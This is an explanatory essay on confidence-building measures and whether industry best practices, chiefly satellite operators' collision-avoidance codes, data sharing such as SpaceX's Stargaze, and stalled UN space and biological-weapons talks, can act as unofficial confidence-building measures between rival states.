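# Industry Best Practices as Unofficial Confidence-Building Measures When Diplomacy Stalls

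## What is a confidence-building measure, and when is one unofficial?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that states take to show or limit what they do so that others are less likely to misread or fear them. Examples include warning neighbours before a large military exercise and keeping a direct line open to a rival government. CBMs developed during the Cold War, when they dealt with armies and nuclear weapons. Governments have since extended them to biology, outer space and cyberspace, and now discuss them for artificial intelligence (AI).

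Most official CBMs require governments to agree, and governments can go years without agreeing. In the meantime, companies with money at stake sometimes write their own rules of conduct, as satellite operators, technology companies, makers of synthetic DNA, private security firms and AI developers have done. An unofficial CBM is a practice that companies or other non-state bodies set without any agreement between states, and that serves some of the same purposes as an official CBM.

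### From the hotline to the Vienna Document

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) address the risk that states will misread each other's actions. A state sees troops moving near its border, cannot tell an exercise from an invasion, and prepares for the worst. The neighbour sees the preparations and does the same. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the standard UN definition of CBMs as planned procedures that keep hostilities from starting or growing and that build trust between countries.

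In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline, a direct link between their leaders for use in a crisis. It had a telegraph line and a radio circuit, and they used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Their Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 restricted military activity in international waters and provided for notice of naval exercises.

The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily announce major military activities, exchange information about them and let others observe them. According to the Act, the danger lay in situations "where states lack clear and timely information" (quoted in Pleil, 2025, *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*). The Stockholm Document of 1986 made the measures verifiable and tied limits on troop numbers to prior notice. The Vienna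 Document of 1990 covered on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information.

Pleil describes CBMs as politically binding. A state that abandons one breaks no treaty, but it loses reputation and trust. CBMs can slow escalation toward a war that nobody intends, but they can do little about a government that has decided to attack. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the same UNIDIR project, lists the usual ways they fail: states carry them out selectively, use them to deceive, or change course when politics at home changes.

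### Three types and a test

UNIDIR's typology sorts confidence-building measures into three types. Transparency measures make policies or activities visible. For example, states declare their vaccine production facilities under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Cooperation measures set up contact between states, as when members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe each name a contact point for cybersecurity. Constraint measures restrict what states may do. The 1999 Vienna Document, for instance, limits how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold in three calendar years.

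Constraint measures are rare. States have accepted them mostly in bilateral or regional deals, and Pleil reports that limits on military activity are the hardest kind of CBM to negotiate. Puscas also applies the label strictly, so a promise to announce troop movements counts as transparency unless the text includes explicit wording about restraint, even though it implies a promise not to make unannounced movements.

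A typology classifies measures by purpose but doesn't establish whether anyone could tell that a state had kept one. Fifteen government experts addressed that problem for outer space in 2012 and 2013. They came from countries with interests as different as those of China, Russia, the United States, Brazil and Nigeria, and they adopted their report by consensus. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures in Outer Space* (2013) lists five questions about any proposed measure, each to be asked twice.

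| | Carrying the measure out | Confirming it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Who should act? | Who will be able to confirm that they acted? |
| What | What is the measure, and do people understand it? | What would count as proof? |
| Why | What good does it do? | Is it clear why confirmation matters? |
| When | When should it happen? | At what point does someone check? |
| How | By what means? | By what means does someone check? |

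The group recommended, for example, that states give advance notice of rocket launches. The launching state describes the mission in the notice so that others don't have to guess the rocket's purpose. Any state able to track the launch can then compare it with the notice. Both columns are therefore easy to fill in for this measure. A pledge to behave responsibly in orbit would not meet the "what" requirement, because nobody could say which manoeuvre had broken it.

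The experts added three criteria. A measure should be clear, practical and proven; other parties should be able to confirm it; and it should reduce the causes of mistrust between states. By "proven" they meant that one or more "actors" had already shown that the measure works. The word "actors" is broader than "states", so a company could try a measure first. But the same report defines CBMs as a means by which governments share information, so a company's trial would be evidence for a measure rather than a CBM itself.

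### Where the term "unofficial CBM" comes from

Agreeing on a list of measures for space was easier than implementing them. States wanted to know more about one another's satellites while revealing less about their own. According to Puscas, this tension led to lengthy attempts to agree on implementation plans and stalled the overall process. The delay gave commercial operators, who were "motivated to protect their own investments", a reason to define best practices in parallel. Best practices are recommended ways of acting that practitioners write and no law enforces. Puscas calls these practices "in effect, 'unofficial CBMs'".

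The term has little support. It appears at the end of one sentence in an overview drawn from a workshop of UNIDIR's own experts. The passage includes no examples of operators or rules, and no evidence that the practices made any government less suspicious of another. It is based on something specialists had noticed, and support for that observation has to come from the rules themselves, starting with those of the satellite operators.

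Many engineers who deal with cyber incidents regard the diplomats' confidence-building measures as a rebranding of standards they had already been using for some time. UNIDIR's experts still saw political value in getting states to agree on the measures.

Peace mediators knew of CBMs from outside government well before 2024. Mason and Siegfried (2013), in *Confidence Building Measures (CBMs) in Peace Processes*, describe measures that a civil society group, Concerned Citizens for Peace, proposed in 2008 during the violence that followed Kenya's disputed election. They included 250,000 text messages and appeals for tolerance from Kenyan music stars. In northeast Kenya in the 1990s, business people joined elders, religious leaders and local authorities in projects to ease tension between clans during drought.

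The best objection to the term comes from the same handbook chapter, in which Mason and Siegfried say that a CBM consists of negotiated actions. Puscas likewise holds that the parties must develop the procedures jointly. When companies from one country, or from a few friendly ones, write a best practice among themselves, no adversary is involved. But the UN experts and UNIDIR both accept that a state can take a CBM unilaterally, without negotiating with anyone. If unilateral measures count, a company's practice does not need a deal to qualify, though it can still fail to qualify if it has no effect on the other side. Mason and Siegfried warn that unreturned gestures may even deepen mistrust, and a company's gesture carries the same risk.

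### What a company practice would have to do

Track 2 dialogue is one of several things that resemble unofficial CBMs. It consists of unofficial talks between experts, former officials or companies from rival countries, whereas an unofficial CBM is something people do as part of their routine work. Track 2 talks can lead to an unofficial CBM. For example, UNIDIR's list of ideas for AI includes Track 2 exchanges on how to report incidents, and if the participants then started reporting incidents, their practice might qualify.

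Self-regulation covers any rules that an industry writes for itself, and most of these, such as advertising codes, have nothing to do with war. Only rules that bear on what states fear from one another can serve as CBMs.

A technical standard is a specification adopted by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. It might set the format in which operators report a satellite's position. The format helps, but any confidence comes from operators sending the reports.

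A treaty legally binds states, whereas a company can drop a best practice whenever it chooses. Parties to the BWC, for example, may never develop or stockpile biological weapons. Some governments insist that even official CBMs must not replace treaties, and the UN experts said that CBMs can help verify arms agreements but cannot substitute for verification.

To substitute for a state measure, a company practice would therefore have to perform at least some of the following functions. The first three come from UNIDIR's types of confidence-building measures, and the last comes from the half of the UN test that concerns confirmation.

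- Make conduct visible. The company publishes what it operates and what it is about to do, early enough for others to use the information.
- Open a channel. It names someone who will answer when a competitor or a foreign government calls with a worry, including at night.
- Limit conduct. It rules out certain actions or certain customers, in words precise enough that an outsider could recognise a breach.
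- Let others check. It gives someone outside the company, ideally someone whom the worried party trusts, the means to confirm that the practice is real.

A company could do all of this without reassuring a rival state about the company's government, which is what a CBM is meant to do. From the company's disclosures, the rival learns about that government only as far as the government relies on the company's systems or submits to its rules. This varies by field. In cyberspace, as Pleil notes, the private sector owns and runs much of the infrastructure, so a rival state can learn something useful from companies' conduct. It can learn little from that conduct about conventional military activity, such as where an army will hold its next tank exercise.

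### How one state can stall the rest

Companies have an opening because intergovernmental talks, in which only states decide, often require consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. For example, members of the BWC once had an Ad Hoc Group working to strengthen the treaty, which has no verification system. The United States then announced that it could not agree to anything the group might produce. Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings, recalls in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) that the need for consensus halted the group, although a number of delegates had wanted to continue.

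A state can also prevent substantive talks by blocking agreement on procedure. Since 2022, Russia has objected to the terms on which observers might attend the annual meetings of BWC members. Until the members agree on those terms, they cannot adopt the rules of procedure they need to hold a substantive meeting. As of December 2025, the meetings since 2022 had done little more than take the formal decisions needed to convene the next year's meeting.

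The working group that BWC members set up in 2022 to try again was encouraged to finish before the end of 2025, but its December 2025 session closed with delegates on page 21 of a 29-page draft and about half of the text agreed. Guthrie complains that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it. By August 2026, 93.5 percent of the draft was agreed or nearly agreed, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and the section on CBMs was complete. But the group must adopt its report by consensus, so the CBM section still depended on agreement on the rest of the report, with five working days left in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

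The rule affects wording as well as timing. Pleil found that states drafting CBMs for cyberspace looked for language everyone could accept and left implementation for later, which helps explain why so many measures are easier to write than to carry out. However, the group behind the 2013 space report finished in a year, with experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council. The report argued that measures developed multilaterally are more likely to be widely adopted, an advantage that a company's best practice initially lacks.

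### How well states keep their own measures

Many official CBMs do not work perfectly, so it would be unfair to judge company rules against ones that do. The longest public record comes from the BWC, whose members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. Since 2011 there have been six forms, covering laboratories and biological defence programmes, outbreaks of disease, publication of research, legislation, past weapons or defence programmes, and vaccine plants. Each state is supposed to submit its return by 15 April.

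Until 2021, no more than half of the treaty's member states submitted returns in any year, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024). The number has climbed since then, reaching a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 member states had submitted returns for that year, according to a background document on the treaty by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The unit has a staff of four and is the closest thing the treaty has to its own organisation.

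Its head, Daniel Feakes, gave delegates a fuller account in August 2025, recorded in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Sixty-three states had sent a return in each of the past six years. Thirty-five had never sent one, down from 62 in 2020. Only 67 states had met the April 2025 deadline. About 65 percent of the returns could be read only by member states.

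Puscas reports that states fail to file returns partly because they lack trained staff, but that unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent problem. Recent figures suggest that staff and know-how matter more than this implies, at least for states filing for the first time. Since 2022 the support unit has run 55 training activities for officials from 145 member states, and nine states filed their first return in 2025. A government that was simply unwilling would be unlikely to ask for this help, though training cannot explain all of the rise in returns, which began earlier.

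The returns that states file may also be of poor quality. A state may tick "nothing new to declare" while its biotechnology industry grows quickly, or file errors because two ministries didn't talk to each other. A return that contradicts public information may raise doubts instead of settling them. The forms have had no major revision since 1991, although biology has changed a great deal since then.

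The BWC returns do well on the part of the UN experts' test that concerns carrying out a measure, because everyone knows who should report, what and when. They offer almost nothing on the part that concerns confirming it. Feakes told delegates that the returns are no substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance. No one is responsible under the treaty for compiling or analysing them, either. Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them working on or with national delegations, conclude that the returns have made no meaningful difference to confidence that states comply. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with a small survey that the support unit conducted at a workshop in late 2024, polling about 60 of the national officials who deal with the treaty. Only 7 percent regularly read other countries' returns and 59 percent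 rarely or never did, although 77 percent thought that discussing the returns together would be worthwhile.

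## How did satellite operators come to write rules that states had not agreed?

The UN experts' report of 2013 gave governments an agreed list of confidence-building measures for space. Governments did not agree on how to carry them out until 2023, when the UN Disarmament Commission produced a set of recommendations, according to *Space Security in Geneva* (Samson and West, 2025). By then satellite operators had an association for pooling orbital data, a consortium for companies that service satellites, and a coalition with its own code of best practices. Most of these groups' rules concern collisions, whereas governments disagreed mainly about weapons. The two subjects overlap when one country cannot tell whether a manoeuvre is careless or hostile.

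### The talks on weapons

China, Russia and many countries of the Global South want a treaty. Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and European governments put more weight on voluntary norms of behaviour, such as not approaching another country's satellite unannounced. A treaty would bind states and could ban the weapons themselves. But its drafters would have to define a space weapon, which is hard because, as *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) points out, a spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris could also disable a rival's satellite. The practical case for norms is that other countries can observe what such a craft does more easily than they can establish what it is for.

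At the urging of China and Russia, experts from 25 governments met in Geneva to prepare for a binding text. During the talks, the United States accused both countries of raising the risk of conflict by developing anti-satellite weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *US accuses China and Russia of undermining space peace push*. The group finished in March 2019 without agreeing on a report.

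Britain then drafted a resolution to create a working group on norms. In 2021 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 163 votes to eight, with nine abstentions. Russia and China voted against it. According to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*, Russia objected that the text addressed space security broadly instead of focusing on preventing an arms race.

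The majority could create the group, but Russia could stop it from producing a report by withholding consensus. In the last week of the talks, in 2023, Russia refused to let the group report on the proposals it had discussed. The next day it blocked even a procedural report, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace research institute, called this "the worst possible outcome". Its researcher Jessica West still judged the process a success, based on what the great majority of delegates had said during the talks.

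A smaller group of government experts worked on legally binding options in 2023 and 2024 and delivered a report. The UN note sending it to the General Assembly appears in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student delegates. The talks have sometimes produced a text, but no round since 2013 has produced rules that the major space powers follow.

The General Assembly had meanwhile created two further working groups, one for each approach, then replaced them with a single group on preventing an arms race in space. This group has two five-day sessions a year until 2028 to agree on recommendations, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*.

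The group spent its first substantive session, in April 2025, arguing over the agenda, and never adopted one. *Open in Name Only* (West 2025) describes the argument. Russia would not treat the meeting as substantive until states had settled every organisational question, and compared the session to a wedding with the wrong bride. China also wanted consensus first. Some delegations refused to adopt an agenda without a programme of work, but the draft agenda let states discuss the programme only after adopting the agenda. The underlying dispute was over an agenda item that covered voluntary norms as well as binding law, because at least one state seemed unwilling to see norms listed. By Friday the delegates had tentative wording for that item.

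They got past this in July 2025 by giving each camp its own track and putting many of the same topics on both. Satellite companies, however, had almost no way to take part. Observers needed approval in advance and could make only one statement each, on the last day. A state that did not identify itself vetoed a research centre at ETH Zurich, and the only observer to speak was the International Committee of the Red Cross. The companies had a large stake in the session, where Russia and Iran argued that commercial satellites supporting military operations could be legitimate targets. Few delegations disputed that, though Britain, Austria and Canada replied that an attacker would still have to spare civilians under the laws of war.

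By then there were obstacles besides Russia. Later in 2025 the United States and Israel opposed the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States was also planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system with interceptors in orbit, though no delegation mentioned it by name in July 2025. If the United States builds the orbital layer, Raju writes, it will be the first state to openly deploy weapons in orbit.

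The working group's third session ran from 6 to 10 July 2026. PhilSA (2026), the Philippine space agency, reported that the country's delegation restated its positions on the use of force and on protecting services that civilians need. Canada and Pakistan presented working papers at a side event, which the organisers described in VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026) as a step from general reflections toward possible outcomes. On the last day, the Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) offered states a list of voluntary measures, including advance notice of launches, manoeuvres and close approaches. After three of the group's eight planned sessions, its supporters were still urging it to start work on an outcome.

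The second year of talks ended with "arguably very little", according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), a summary of reporting by Breaking Defense. The summary does not name the working group, though the place and timing match. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reported that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said China had used a weapon from space for the first time and tried to hide it. It also reported that the US Air Force secretary had confirmed American weapons tests in space.

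### Operators had started earlier

The dates only partly fit UNIDIR's account that companies wrote best practices while the official process dragged on. Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES, three of the largest operators, founded the Space Data Association in 2009, four years before the experts' 2013 report, so stalled talks on that report cannot explain its founding. Earlier in 2009, a working Iridium communications satellite had collided with a dead Russian one. Members send the association their predicted orbits and planned manoeuvres, and it compares them and warns members of close approaches.

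The Consortium for Execution of Rendezvous and Servicing Operations (CONFERS) works with companies that inspect, refuel or repair satellites in orbit. It began with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The consortium wrote principles for these missions, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) built on them in ISO 24330, a technical standard published in 2022.

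Satellite servicing attracts more military suspicion than most commercial activity in orbit. International law does not explicitly require a state to announce that its spacecraft will approach another, or to keep a distance. China launched a refuelling spacecraft in January 2025 and released little information about it, and American specialists speculated about its purpose when it manoeuvred that June and November. In March 2025 some US officials described manoeuvres among five Chinese spacecraft as practice for "dogfighting". Raju objects that all five belonged to China and that nothing about them showed preparation for combat.

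A servicing company that announces its approach and has the other operator's consent leaves observers much less to guess about. This practice could partly serve as a CBM, at least for commercial missions. But a Chinese official has reason to be wary of the principles, because the Pentagon paid companies to start writing them. ISO's involvement helps, because its members are national standards bodies, including China's. Neither the principles nor the standard obliges a military to explain what its own satellites are doing.

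### What the Space Safety Coalition asks of operators

In 2007, governments agreed on guidelines for limiting space debris. In 2019, states on the UN's committee for peaceful uses of space approved 21 guidelines on keeping space usable in the long term, and the Space Safety Coalition published the first version of its code the same year. States had thus agreed on a good deal about safety, but only in general terms, and operators supplied numbers and procedures.

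The Space Safety Coalition gave a technical reason for writing its own rules. Its *Best Practices for the Sustainability of Space Operations* (May 2024) explains that existing guidelines did not anticipate constellations of the size companies now launch. It does not mention the deadlock over weapons.

Operators who endorse the code should exchange, at a minimum, contact details, predicted orbits, planned manoeuvres and information on whether each satellite can manoeuvre. The predictions should hold for at least four days in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 kilometres) and seven days in geostationary orbit (about 36,000 kilometres up). Operators should also aim to know where their satellites are, and where they will be 48 hours later, to within 500 metres.

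Contact details and orbits are of little use if both satellites dodge in the same direction, so the code includes rules on who moves.

- The more manoeuvrable satellite normally gives way.
- If the two are equally able to manoeuvre, a satellite travelling to or from its working orbit gives way to one already in place.
- A crewed spacecraft usually moves itself, because its controllers prefer to keep the decision in their own hands.
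- Operators of two satellites that both avoid collisions automatically should agree beforehand on which will move.

Operators of automatic systems should also publish an explanation of how those systems work and let peers review it. Together, these practices require more openness than most official CBMs for space. They also apply where a misreading would begin, between two control rooms with a few hours to act.

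The code's main practices can be judged by the UN experts' test, which requires that a measure be possible to confirm as well as to carry out.

| Practice | What the code asks | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing orbits | Predictions valid for four days in low orbit, seven in geostationary | Anyone who receives them and has independent tracking |
| Avoiding collisions | Manoeuvre above a risk of 1 in 10,000 and bring it below 1 in 100,000 | Trackers see the manoeuvre, but need the operator's data to check the estimate |
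| Disposing of satellites | 95 percent success, within five years in low orbit | Anyone with tracking, but only years later |
| Avoiding deliberate break-ups | Avoid those that endanger other nations' interests, satellites or crews | Anyone able to detect the debris |

The 95 percent disposal figure is stricter than the 90 percent in ISO's standard and in the guidelines of the space agencies' joint debris committee. Out of 1,000 satellites, a 90 percent success rate leaves up to 100 dead in orbit, and a 95 percent rate leaves up to 50. Operators who plan to take as long as 25 years to dispose of satellites in low orbit should reach 99 percent.

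### How much risk the collision rule removes

The rule on avoiding collisions applies to satellites that climb above 400 kilometres but stay below or outside geosynchronous orbit. Suppose an operator faces 1,000 close approaches in a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. The expected number of collisions is the number of approaches multiplied by the chance in each:

1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1

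If the operator manoeuvres every time and brings each chance down to 1 in 100,000, the sum becomes:

1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01

The operator has cut its expected collisions from one in ten such years to one in a hundred. The target in a separate clause of the same document is a larger cut, by a factor of at least 10^1.5 (about 32), which would leave roughly one expected collision in 300 such years. An operator could meet the first target while missing the second.

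The code limits the risk of each encounter but not the total risk across a fleet. An operator with 10,000 close approaches, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of collision, never reaches the code's threshold for moving a satellite, yet by the same multiplication its expected number of collisions is 0.5.

Astroscale (2023), which develops debris removal and satellite servicing, raised this objection when it endorsed all but three clauses of the code: the disposal percentages, the manoeuvre threshold and the related threshold for planning manoeuvres. It wanted operators to calculate and limit the risk from an entire system. It also argued that the disposal rate an operator achieves matters more than the rate it predicts, and that a single percentage for satellites of every size gives operators of large systems too little reason to plan more thoroughly. Astroscale would profit from stricter rules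 on dead satellites, but its arithmetic is correct.

Some fleets are now so large that they could follow the code and still be dangerous. SpaceX reported about 145,000 avoidance manoeuvres by its Starlink internet satellites in the first half of 2025, according to Ma's *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Comes Up With Yet Another New Business Model*, citing PC Magazine, puts the number for the second half at nearly 150,000, against fewer than 7,000 in the whole of 2022. An operator that made 150,000 manoeuvres in six months and left a risk of exactly 1 in 100,000 each time would expect 1.5 collisions in that period. This is not a forecast for Starlink, because SpaceX manoeuvres at much lower risks than the code's threshold.

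### Who signed, and to what

Endorsers promise to "promote and strive to implement" the practices. The code has no provision for reporting, inspection or expulsion, so an endorser that tried and failed would be hard to distinguish from one that never tried. Exchanges of data must also respect trade secrets and each country's export rules, which gives a company a lawful reason to withhold data from operators in a rival country. The list of endorsers omits Astroscale's exceptions, so a reader would have to find the company's own statement to learn of them.

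The May 2024 list has 42 names. Fewer than half describe themselves as commercial operators, and the others include consultants, parts makers, tracking companies and associations. Intelsat, SES, Iridium and Planet are on the list, as is the Airbus team that runs Britain's Skynet military communications satellites, so the code has at least a small link to military operations.

SpaceX is not among the code's endorsers, and neither is any Chinese operator. Starlink made up nearly 72 percent of the more than 13,000 satellites in orbit in December 2025, so the endorsers control a small part of the traffic the code is meant to govern. For building confidence between rivals, the absence of Chinese operators matters most. The brokerage CSC Financial, quoted by Ma, estimates that Chinese and American constellations could together account for about 85 percent of constellation satellites in low orbit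 if companies launch everything they have planned.

The code comes closest to arms control in its clause on break-ups, which says endorsers "should avoid" deliberately breaking up or ramming an object where this puts other nations' interests, satellites or crews at risk. In April 2022 the United States made a comparable pledge not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth, and more than 30 other governments later did the same. China and Russia, which have both carried out such tests, did not join them.

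The companies' clause is wider because it covers any deliberate break-up, including one caused by a collision between two satellites in orbit. But its wording is weaker, since the governments said they would not test anti-satellite missiles and the companies said only that they should avoid harm to others. The companies also gave up very little, because they had no such missiles to test. The Secure World Foundation's July 2026 proposal to the UN working group would apply the wider scope to the right parties by having states commit not to do anything that intentionally creates large amounts of debris.

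### Two hundred metres over the Pacific rivalry

On 10 December 2025 CAS Space, a Chinese commercial launch company, launched nine satellites on a Kinetica 1 rocket from Jiuquan in north-western China. Three days later Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX vice-president in charge of Starlink, wrote on X that one of the nine had come within about 200 metres of Starlink-6079, at an altitude of roughly 560 kilometres. He said that nobody had coordinated the deployment with operators of satellites already in orbit.

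CAS Space replied the same day that it was contacting the parties involved. It said that it uses ground-based tracking to choose launch windows that avoid known satellites and debris, and that this is mandatory for all its launches. In a second post it added that if the approach happened about 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, its mission had already ended and coordination was up to the satellites' operators. Nicolls thanked the company for engaging and hoped for better coordination in future.

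The two accounts are compatible. CAS Space may have avoided every known object at launch, and a satellite may still have drifted or manoeuvred close to a Starlink two days later, with nobody responsible for warning SpaceX. The coalition's code has a similar gap. Its clause on launches asks operators to choose launch companies that prevent collisions "throughout the deployment phase", but not afterwards. Other clauses would have covered the next two days, because they ask operators to exchange contact details and orbits, and require a satellite on the way to its working orbit to give way. But neither SpaceX nor CAS Space had endorsed them, and after the event the two companies were working out on social media who was responsible.

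Cao Meng, vice-president of the Chinese company Emposat, disputed SpaceX's account more directly. Cao said the 200-metre figure needed checking because Americans track Chinese satellites from outside and may do so inaccurately. Cao also thought SpaceX was using the incident to press operators everywhere to publish their orbits, and argued that governments would have to negotiate rules on data sharing and avoidance because companies could not settle them alone. Cao had an interest in the dispute, since Emposat provided tracking and control for nearly all the satellites on that rocket.

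The argument still has some merit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to supervise what their companies do in space, so Beijing is responsible for supervising a Chinese operator that sends its plans to an American competitor. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government also objected to companies using space to intervene in other countries' wars, which Raju reads as a probable reference to SpaceX's support for Ukraine. Chinese officials may see publishing orbits and manoeuvre plans as giving useful information to a foreign military's supplier.

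A dispute over whether two satellites passed 200 metres apart would take minutes to settle with shared orbital data. Waiting for governments means waiting for bodies like the one in Geneva, which went a week without adopting an agenda.

### Stargaze: warnings in exchange for orbits

In late January 2026 SpaceX announced Stargaze, a system that can track other operators' satellites even if those operators don't cooperate. Satellites carry star trackers, small cameras that photograph the stars to work out which way the satellite is facing. Other satellites and debris also appear in the pictures. Stargaze collects about 30 million of these sightings a day from nearly 30,000 cameras on the Starlink fleet, and uses them to calculate orbits and predict close approaches. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, a warning takes minutes, compared with an industry standard of several hours.

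SpaceX illustrates the difference with an encounter in late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite, a safe distance. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite, whose operator was not sharing its orbits, manoeuvred and cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned its own manoeuvre. SpaceX did not name the other operator, and the distances differ from those in the CAS Space case. SpaceX published the account to promote its product, but it shows why a contact list alone may be too slow.

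SpaceX opened Stargaze, its sharing platform, to outside operators on 25 August 2026, after more than a dozen operators had tested it (SatNews, 2026). The service is free. In return, an operator submits precise positions and planned manoeuvres, which SpaceX compares with its own catalogue and with Starlink's orbits. SpaceX hopes this exchange will persuade more operators to share their data.

That gives a free rider, an operator that benefits from others' restraint but exercises none, some reason to change. The pressure is limited, however, because SpaceX publishes Starlink's predicted orbits every hour for anyone to use. Starlink satellites will also dodge the satellites of an operator that shares nothing, because SpaceX does not want to lose its own. Such an operator does lose Stargaze's warnings about objects other than Starlink satellites.

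Unlike the coalition's code, Stargaze also covers both halves of the UN experts' test, because operators announce their plans and cameras show whether the satellites followed them. But an American company with military customers does the checking, and a state that distrusts SpaceX is unlikely to be reassured by SpaceX watching its satellites more closely.

Americans also have worries about relying on the service. One US government specialist told Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils 'Stargaze' space tracking system* (2026) that it covers only the lower part of low Earth orbit, because star trackers are not telescopes. In its user guide, Starlink's *Stargaze*, SpaceX concedes that the system does not track every object in the public radar catalogues and tells operators that their own data remain the best source for where their satellites are going.

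A contributor to Aerospace America objects to depending on any single system, however good, because thousands of identical cameras feeding one set of models can share the same error. The writer wants several independent trackers to publish their disagreements so that operators can investigate them. A free service could make this harder by taking customers from companies that sell tracking data. Gabriel Swiney of the US Office of Space Commerce said in SpaceNews' *Stargazing into the future of SSA* that he would watch for that effect on smaller companies.

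### The government alternative

Swiney's office is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), a public system that gives civil and private operators basic tracking data and collision warnings. The US military has long provided these for free and would like to hand over the job so that it can concentrate on threats. The Trump administration tried to cancel TraCSS in its 2026 budget request, arguing that private companies could do the work. The programme continued, and it had 17 pilot users when it opened a waiting list in February 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *OSC Opens TraCSS “Waitlist” for Satellite Operators* (2026).

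TraCSS and Stargaze are more closely linked than the budget fight suggests. SpaceX was the tenth company or agency to test TraCSS, and its size let the government try screening planned manoeuvres on a large scale, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. Stargaze builds on research that SpaceX did under an agreement with the same office.

Richard DalBello, who used to run that office, welcomed Stargaze but argued that traffic coordination still needs a "neutral, standards-based backbone" independent of any operator's incentives or terms of service. SpaceX could change its terms or stop offering the service at any time. TraCSS would protect SpaceX's competitors against that, but it would do less for a Chinese operator, to whom a database run by the US Department of Commerce is no more neutral than one run by SpaceX. DalBello described TraCSS as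 something Washington could stand behind "with allies and partners".

Governments have a forum for the question Cao raised. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in 2025 the United Arab Emirates, with American support, secured a UN expert group in Vienna on sharing satellite-tracking data, and that its members first met in person in February 2026. Unlike the working group in Geneva, it deals with safety, not weapons, and states may bring technical experts from their companies. Ryan Guglietta, who represented the US State Department, hoped for "practical, tangible outcomes" that would help operators communicate and avoid collisions.

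## Why do companies bind themselves, and does it change what they do?

Satellite operators share data on their orbits mainly because a collision could destroy their own satellites. In other industries the danger to any one company is less direct, and companies accept voluntary rules for more mixed reasons. Those reasons affect how closely a company follows a rule once doing so becomes expensive.

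### What a company gains

Some companies bind themselves to protect a reputation they share with competitors. In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's favourable rating in opinion polls fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that a few boats can ruin for everyone. Unlike a fishery or an orbit, however, a reputation can sometimes be protected by changing what people think rather than what the industry does.

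Companies may also save money on insurance and contracts. An insurer may charge a company less if it trusts the company's safety practices, and a customer who can ask for a recognised standard does not have to inspect every supplier. Membership can also help in court, where a company accused of environmental damage could cite its industry's code as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

A new industry may need rules before it can find customers. Few satellite owners would let another company's spacecraft dock with theirs without knowing how it would approach, so satellite-servicing companies had a commercial reason to write principles for such missions.

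Companies may sign a code for the sake of their reputation, whether they are careful and want to stand out or careless and want to blend in. King and Lenox warn that a shared code can become a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell companies apart when all of them have signed it.

Finally, companies may want to shape the rules before a government writes them. Nash, in a chapter published by the US National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and officials thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. The association behind the chemical industry's code traces its origins to 1872, when a few sulphuric acid producers organised to protect themselves from harmful regulation.

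### Who pays for care that benefits everyone

If one company's accident leads to a strict new law, the law binds its competitors too. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry. Each company would therefore like the others to be careful while it saves the expense. Mancur Olson analysed this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). An example with made-up numbers shows how it works.

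Suppose careful conduct costs a satellite operator 4 and produces benefits worth 10 by leaving less debris in orbit. All operators share those benefits in proportion to fleet size.

- An operator with a tenth of all satellites gains 1 from its own care and pays 4, so it refrains.
- An operator with half of all satellites gains 5 and pays 4, so it acts even if nobody else does.

With these numbers, an operator will act alone if it owns more than 40 percent of the satellites.

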